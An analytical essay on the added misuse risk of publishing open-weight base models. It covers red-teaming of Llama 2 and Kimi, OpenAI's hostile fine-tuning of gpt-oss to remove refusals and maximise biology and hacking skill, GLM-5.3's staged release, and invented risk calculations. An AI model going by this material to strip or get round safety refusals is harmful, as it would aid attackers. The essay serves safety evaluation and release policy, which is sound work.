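Meta released base and chat versions of Llama 2 in 2023. *Llama 2* (2023) reports how the base models scored on three automatic safety benchmarks, which measured whether they repeated common misconceptions, wrote toxic text, or described some groups of people more favourably than others. The largest base model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time, and its chat version 0.01%. None of the benchmarks tested whether a model would help someone commit a crime.

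Meta put far more effort into testing the chat models. More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, tried to make Meta's models produce harmful output, and some tested whether the models could help produce weapons. Over several rounds, the number of successful attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. Meta then had people rate the chat models' answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts, with three raters for each.

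The purpose of the tests partly explains the difference in effort. Meta used the attacks as training data for the chat models, and a base model has no safety training to improve. Meta had also left toxic text in the pretraining data, partly so that others could adapt the base models to tasks such as detecting hate speech. It warned developers to deploy the base models only after significant safety tuning, but an attacker can ignore that warning.

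Moonshot AI similarly split its 2025 tests of Kimi K2, testing the base model on general knowledge, coding, mathematics and Chinese, and trying adversarial prompts only on the chat version. The chat version passed every test in the crime category when the requests were plain, but only about 58% when software repeatedly reworked them to get past its refusals.

DeepSeek tested its V4 base models on 24 capability benchmarks. The main evaluations of the chat versions in *DeepSeek-V4* don't cover safety either. They consist of standard benchmarks and practical work such as Chinese writing, search and coding. DeepSeek may have run safety tests that it didn't publish, but on this evidence it tested the chat models for misuse no better than the base models. For a newer base model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports capability benchmarks and how well the model predicts unseen text.

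Even a thorough test of a chat model may reveal little about its base if the chat model can still refuse requests. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open models included no tests of altered versions. They knew of only one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

### The government assessment of Kimi K3

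Governments now test some open models too. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They tested the model Moonshot AI had launched on 16 July, before its weights were due to become public. The assessment does not mention a base model.

The table gives the main results. The exact ExploitBench percentages come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each. The second test is a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

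| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench flaws on which the model gained the ability to run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulation was also easier than a real attack, because nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. The institutes ran only some of their usual tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted.

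Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations in these tests. If Moonshot AI published a base model from the same family, its lack of refusals would therefore give attackers little extra help with this kind of hacking. The base model would probably also be worse at it, since both tests involve long tasks with tools, and developers mostly teach models to do such tasks in post-training.

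The assessment doesn't show that the same conclusion holds for biology, where the chat model might refuse more often. The scores also don't show the most that someone could achieve by training the model further. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score through post-training alone when it made GLM-5.3. An attacker with enough skill and money could attempt something similar with Kimi K3's chat weights, and would start further ahead than with a base model.

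### OpenAI's search for the worst case

A developer can try to find out how dangerous a model could become by attacking it before release. OpenAI argues in its gpt-oss model card that a proper risk assessment of an open-weight model should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI attacked gpt-oss-120b for this purpose.

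OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, using expert data and a web browser, and separately in hacking, using 264 practice challenges. OpenAI kept the altered weights private.

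The researchers compared the results with those of three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but scored lower than o3 on the other internal tests. It generally beat the other open models, though often only by a small margin. On a new test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, both the altered and unaltered versions were clearly ahead of the other open models. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the altered version scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek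 R1 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Training made little difference to hacking scores. The unaltered gpt-oss never refused a request in the hacking tests, so removing refusals could not help. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3. None of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

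The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered. They had not given the rival open models the same hostile training, so they probably overestimated gpt-oss's lead. OpenAI's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field.

OpenAI started from a nearly finished chat model, so the study never tested the base model directly, but it is still useful evidence about the base. Someone starting from the base model would first have to replace OpenAI's post-training, which the imagined attacker lacked the resources to do. If that attacker can get further with the chat weights, the worst result from the chat model is also an upper limit for the base model. A developer with such a result can reasonably defend testing only the chat model.

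### Where the ceiling fails

Tse and colleagues write that ordinary tests show the least a model could do in the worst case, while simulated tampering gives a tighter upper limit. That limit depends on how much effort the testers made, because a tampering test only shows the best result they achieved, and somebody else may do better.

Wallace and colleagues accept that they may not have brought out the model's full hacking ability. Their hacking data included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and they gave the model fairly simple tools. They tried several other ways of improving the hacking scores, but none added more than four percentage points. This makes it less likely that they missed an easy gain, though they could still have missed a difficult one.

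They also suggest that more pretraining, for example on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, might raise the biology scores further. A base model could be a better starting point for this, because training a chat model on large amounts of raw text may weaken its post-trained skills, although the Intern-S1 results are slight evidence against this. The missing biology text may not have limited gpt-oss much. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related sources, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction.

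A worst-case test of dangerous skills would also miss memorised text, which a base model may reproduce more readily than a stripped chat model. A developer worried about copyright or privacy would need to test for this separately.

If developers found a durable post-training safeguard, it would lower the chat model's score but not the base model's. The better it worked, the less developers could learn about the base from testing the chat model. This was not a problem for gpt-oss, since OpenAI removed nearly all the refusals.

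Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests after any material change to a model's training data, post-training methods or form of release. Publishing the base model arguably counts as such a change, because that checkpoint lacks the post-training that the developer tested.

### A test of all three models

A developer with an unpublished base model can measure the difference directly. No standard procedure exists, but a reasonable one would have six steps:

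1. Write a set of harmful requests covering the threats that matter most, along with similar but harmless requests.
2. Put the same requests to the base model, the chat model and a stripped copy of the chat model that stays inside the company.
3. Give each model the best prompt that the testers can find for it.
4. Score willingness and usefulness separately.
5. Train the base model lightly to follow ordinary instructions, and repeat the capability tests.
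6. Report the differences between the models, with their uncertainty.

An evaluation needs to compare the base model with both the unaltered chat model and a copy stripped of its refusals. The base model could offer something new to people who would otherwise use the unaltered chat model, but nothing to those who can already alter the weights or find a stripped copy.

Testers should spend about the same effort finding the best prompt for each model, which Wang, Chen and colleagues did not do. They should also develop the prompts on practice requests and save the test requests for the final evaluation. Otherwise, a prompt could do well only because they had adjusted it to suit those requests. Some of the requests should need several turns, since earlier base models did badly on follow-up questions.

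OpenAI's biology tests show why willingness and usefulness need separate scores. On one set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the hostile training, it scored above OpenAI's estimate of about 20% for human experts. The zero measured only the model's willingness to answer, not its knowledge. A base model may answer nearly everything and get most of it wrong, so testers who count every attempt as a success would overestimate its usefulness.

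The people judging the answers should not know which model wrote them. For technical subjects, at least some judges need to be experts who can tell whether an answer would work.

The light training in step 5 guards against underestimating the base model. A base model may fail a long hacking task because it doesn't use the tools in the expected format, and an attacker could fix that with modest training. If the scores rise sharply after the training, the original scores were low mostly because of the format. If they stay well below the stripped chat model's, the developer has better evidence that the base model lacks the skill. The developer should report the trained base model's results separately, since an ordinary user could not easily get the same improvement.

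### How certain the difference is

Suppose the stripped chat model complies with 216 of 240 harmful requests (90%) and the base model with 228 (95%). The base model complied more often by 5 percentage points, but a different set of requests would have given a somewhat different result. For two separate samples of n requests, with compliance rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximate 95% interval is:

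**(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]**

Here the square root is about 0.024, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.047, or 4.7 points, so the interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 9.7 points. The base model is probably more compliant, but the true difference could be negligible or almost twice the measured one. Narrowing the margin to 2 points either way would take about 1,320 requests for each model.

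The formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. But both models receive the same requests, so the developer can compare them one request at a time and often get a more precise estimate. Suppose the base model complied with 16 requests that the stripped model refused, and refused 4 that the stripped model complied with. The difference is still 12 requests, or 5 points, but the interval narrows to about 1.4 to 8.6 points.

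Collecting several answers to each request also helps, especially with base models, whose answers can vary a lot. But eight answers to each of 240 requests give less information than single answers to 1,920 separate requests, because answers to the same request tend to be similar. Splitting the results by subject makes them much less certain. With 30 requests on each subject, the margin around the same 5-point difference would be about 13 points either way, so the test could not show which model was more compliant.

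Published intervals can also be narrower than labeled. Wallace and colleagues call the intervals for their hacking results 95% intervals, but they describe taking the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of repeated samples, which covers only 90% of them.

A difference in compliance may not matter much if the more compliant model gives fewer useful answers. Suppose experts judge that 150 of the stripped model's answers would help an attacker, compared with 90 of the base model's. Most attackers would then do better with the stripped model, even though it refuses more often. They could still turn to the base model when the stripped one failed, so the developer should also count the requests that only the base model answered usefully. Six such requests would be 2.5% of the total, with an interval of about 1% to 5%. The testers should then retry those six several times on the stripped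 model, since it may have failed by chance.

If there were none, the true share could still be as high as about 1.2%, or one request in 80. Even a rate that low could matter for biological weapons. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 requests with no cases, and good technical questions are hard to produce. For the new laboratory troubleshooting test in OpenAI's study, experts with doctorates submitted more than 100 procedures from their own work. After quality checks, OpenAI kept 52, with three questions each, or 156 in total.

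## Calculating the added risk and choosing how to release

Testing can show a developer how often a base model complies with harmful requests and how useful its answers are. To use the formula for added risk, the developer also needs to know how many people would misuse the model, how many of them already have something as good, and how much harm each could do. The example below uses invented numbers to show which inputs matter most, so its results don't estimate the risk of any real model.

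### Three invented cases

Suppose 1,000 ordinary users, 100 skilled developers and 10 professional teams want to misuse a model. Each user, developer or team that obtains a useful model that complies with harmful requests causes one unit of harm (h = 1). B, the harm that only the base model makes possible, is zero.

In case 1, stripped copies of the chat model are already circulating. In case 2, the developer has just published the chat model, and nobody has shared a stripped copy. In case 3, the chat model has a safeguard that few people can remove, and no other open model is as capable.

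| Case | Chance of success without the base (ordinary, skilled, professional) | Chance of success with the base | Successes without the base | Successes with the base | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stripped copies circulate | 0.60, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.61, 0.95, 1.00 | 705 | 715 | 1.4% |
| 2. No copies yet | 0.10, 0.80, 1.00 | 0.20, 0.85, 1.00 | 190 | 295 | 55% |
| 3. Durable safeguard | 0.02, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.85, 1.00 | 36 | 295 | About eightfold |

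In case 1, the total number of successes without the base model is 1,000 × 0.60 + 100 × 0.95 + 10 × 1.00, or 705. Publishing the base model adds ten successes, all by ordinary users who manage to use it but couldn't find or run a good stripped copy.

In case 2, releasing the base model adds 105 successes, 100 of them by ordinary users. Only a fifth of ordinary users get anything useful out of the base model, but that is twice as many as could get past the chat model's refusals by themselves.

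In case 3, the base adds 259 successes: 180 by ordinary users, 75 by skilled developers and 4 by professional teams. The chances of success with the base are the same as in case 2, so the base model is no more dangerous. The release adds more risk because the safeguard had limited total successes to 36, and people can use the base to get around it.

Case 2 is also temporary, since stripped copies of recent large models have appeared within weeks. Suppose misusers spread their attempts evenly over a year and good stripped copies appear after three weeks. Publishing both models on the same day would then add about 15 successes over the year, and publishing the base model three weeks later would avoid about six of them. The delay would avoid more if misusers rushed to try the new model, and fewer if those who failed at first tried again once copies appeared.

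### When a few misusers do most of the harm

A professional team could do far more damage than an ordinary user. If h is 100 for professional teams and stays at 1 for everyone else, releasing the base raises the total in case 1 from 1,695 to 1,705. The increase is still only ten units of harm, because every professional team could already succeed without the base.

In case 3, the total rises from 630 to 1,285. The four extra professional teams cause 400 of the 655 added units, although they are a tiny share of the extra successes.

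A developer should report the added harm as well as the ratio, because the ratio can fall while the added harm rises. In case 3, giving professional teams more weight cuts the increase from eightfold to about twofold, but the added harm grows from 259 units to 655.

A small percentage increase in risk can also mean a large amount of harm. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that releasing open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. If an open chat model already carried that risk and releasing its base model added another 1.4%, as in case 1, the base model would add about 1,400 expected deaths a year. The 1.4% is invented and Greenblatt calls his estimate very uncertain, but a developer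 can't dismiss a 1.4% increase without knowing how large the existing risk is.

### Which numbers evidence can supply

Cases 1 and 2 differ mainly in the availability of stripped copies, which the model's developer can check by searching for copies and testing whether they work. The developer can also attack its own chat model to see how much effort skilled developers and professional teams would need to remove the safeguards.

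The chances for ordinary users are harder to estimate because they depend on what people can find and use. A developer could run a trial in which volunteers attempt harmless stand-in tasks, some with access to the base model and some without. The trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in case 2, from 10% to 20%. It would need about 37,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference in case 1, from 60% to 61%.

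A trial of realistic size could therefore reveal a situation like case 2, but it couldn't confirm that the added risk in case 1 is as small as it looks. If two groups of 200 people had success rates of 60% and 61%, the true difference could still be more than ten percentage points, which would mean about 100 extra successes instead of ten.

These chances can also change after release. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish releasing a model from making it accessible, which also depends on cost, hardware and ease of use. They note that a simple interface can let malicious people with few computer skills use a model. If somebody put a base model on a website with good worked examples already in the prompt, the chance for ordinary users could rise well above the developer's estimate.

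The number of misusers is probably the least reliable input. Greenblatt writes that his estimate depends heavily on the number of bioterrorists who are at least slightly competent, and that a few widely reported incidents could inspire more. Doubling every group in the example would double the added harm but leave the percentages unchanged. A developer can therefore be fairly sure which case applies but have little idea of the total harm.

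B needs a separate estimate. If easier extraction of private information added 20 units of harm in case 1, the effect of the base release would rise from 10 units to 30.

### What people lose without the base

Researchers need base models mainly to find out what post-training does. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tests whether post-training makes models invent more references. This requires base models, which developers of closed models don't offer, so the study uses three open models, each with its base and three later stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) similarly compares six base models with their post-trained versions.

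*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) uses 14 pairs of base and post-trained models to measure how much post-training reduces a model's gains from extra computing at the time of answering. The models' developers had not fully disclosed their methods, so the comparison can't identify which part of post-training causes the reduction. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) attributes slow progress on a related question to a shortage of open models published at every stage of training. A base model is more useful to researchers when the developer also publishes the stages between it and the final model.

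Companies and smaller laboratories use base models as a starting point for their own post-training. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) presents a way to choose among them without fully fine-tuning each candidate. Base models may also have direct uses. *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (2025) cites work suggesting that they are more creative than post-trained models and better at handling uncertainty and reflecting a range of views. It proposes a system in which base and post-trained versions take turns writing parts of the same answer.

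The developer should count only the added benefit of releasing the base model, just as it counts only the added risk. Researchers already have many open base models, including the Olmo, Gemma and Llama models in these studies. Another one of similar size and design would help them less than the first did.

Very large base models may also help fewer researchers. The base models in *Represented but misread* and *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* have between 3 and 35 billion parameters, and the largest in the citation study has 70 billion. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running a model with 405 billion parameters would take at least $200,000 worth of GPUs, even when compressed. A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. Someone replied that the benefits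 of large open models would probably grow as tools for studying them improved.

A developer could therefore meet much of the demand by publishing the base version of a smaller model in the same family. This would not help people who study effects that appear only in very large models, or companies that want the strongest starting point.

### Choosing how to release

The developer can publish both models at once, publish the base model later, give it only to vetted researchers, or withhold it. Published weights can't be recalled, so poor estimates of the added risk are a reason to start with a more cautious option.

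In case 1, publishing both models at once is easy to defend for most kinds of misuse. Withholding the base model would prevent only 10 of 715 successes. If each success were a fraud costing $50,000, those ten would add $500,000 of harm, and a base model that many laboratories and companies used could well be worth more than that. Restricting it to vetted researchers would prevent at most the same ten successes and would shut out many people with good uses for it. If the model could help with biological weapons, ten extra successes could outweigh all these benefits, and the developer would have to reconsider publishing the chat model as well.

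In case 2, the developer has more reason to publish the base later. Researchers lose a few weeks, which rarely matters much, and the developer gains time for more tests. Waiting for working copies of the stripped chat model would be better than fixing a date in advance, because the base keeps its advantage for longer if those copies are late or badly made. This means waiting for other people to break the developer's safeguards, and if nobody does, the developer may be in case 3.

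In case 3, the developer has a strong reason to withhold the base model or restrict it to vetted researchers. Publishing it would add 259 successes to the baseline of 36. At $50,000 of harm each, that adds about $13 million, and a more dangerous kind of misuse could do far more harm. Case 3 is still hypothetical for safeguards added in post-training, because fine-tuning can quickly remove current safeguards of that kind.

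Vetted access would keep some of the research benefit, but the weights could leak. Suppose the developer gives them to 20 research groups, and each has a 1% chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is about 18%, so on average vetted access adds about 47 successes, more than doubling the original 36. The developer could reduce this risk by keeping the base model on its own servers and letting researchers run their experiments there. The researchers would need access to the model's internal workings as well as its answers because, as Tse and colleagues point out, some safety research can't be done through an ordinary online service.

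Greenblatt thinks open models with dangerous biological skills could still do more good than harm, mainly by helping outside researchers reduce the risk of AI takeover. But he says these benefits would be substantially smaller if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to their models. Giving vetted researchers good access to a base model would likewise weaken the case for publishing it.

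The developer could withhold the base model temporarily and publish it once people had broken the chat model's safeguard, or once another open model had the same dangerous skills without a safeguard.

### GLM-5.3's staged release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and, according to Axios, at first gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, write that the company then offered broader access through an online service, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

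The German site KIberblick reports that the GLM-5.3 weights went up on Hugging Face on 28 August. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

The delay gave Z.ai and its partners two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. It may also have given defenders time to fix software flaws. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai opened a public register of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek, and Axios reports that Z.ai credits its GLM models with finding them. Fixing such flaws before the weights come out reduces the damage each successful misuser can do, which lowers h, but two weeks is probably too short to fix most of them.

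The controls largely ended once the weights were public. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would be unable to control how people modified or used the weights. According to the Chinese site ITHome, the licence requires a safety review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer GLM-5.3 as a service. This requirement covers none of the misusers in the example. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary restrictions with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

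The staged release does not appear to have included a base model. The *GLM-5.3* model card does not mention one. GLM-5.3 shares its base with GLM-5.2, so the base might be expected in Z.ai's *GLM-5.2* collection on Hugging Face, but that collection contains only the post-trained model and a compressed version of it. The release therefore shows how to stage a chat model, and Z.ai has not said whether it would treat the base the same way.

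If Z.ai published the base, the added risk from hacking would probably be small even if nobody had made a stripped copy. The base lacks the skills that GLM-5.3 gained in post-training, and the older chat model, GLM-5.2, already helps with hacking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop software exploits. But CAISI described the model's performance on safeguards and security as mixed overall, so Z.ai would need separate estimates for other kinds of misuse.

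### Errors in the estimate

Comparing the base release with a world in which neither model is public greatly overstates the risk. In case 1, it would attribute all 715 successes to the base, when the base adds only ten. Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths uses a baseline with no open models of that capability, which suits a decision about whether to publish any version. Someone deciding about the base alone can't use the whole figure. Assuming that stripped copies exist because they usually do can understate the risk. A developer that made this assumption in case 2 would expect ten extra successes and get 105.

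Treating the model's willingness to attempt a harmful request as harm also inflates the estimate. Suppose that in case 2, 40% of ordinary users can get the base model to attempt such a request, but only half of those users get a useful answer. Counting every attempt as a success would raise the apparent effect of the release from 105 to 305.

Even accurate estimates can lead to a bad result if developers approve each release separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can compound into a large total risk even if each release seems acceptable. If ten releases each added ten successes to case 1, the total would rise from 705 to 805, or 14%. The tenth release would look like an increase of only 1.3%, because the baseline would already include the first nine.

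In the example, this kind of growth could raise the total to at most 1,110, which would happen if every misuser succeeded. But newer models may also attract more misusers or let each one do more damage, and neither has as clear a limit.

A single developer can create the same problem by splitting up a release. It might publish a chat model because rivals already offer something similar, then the base model because the chat model is public, and then training data because both models are. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the accumulated increase in capabilities should change their threshold for release. A developer could also compare each release both with what is public now and with what was public on a fixed date, such as the start of the previous year.
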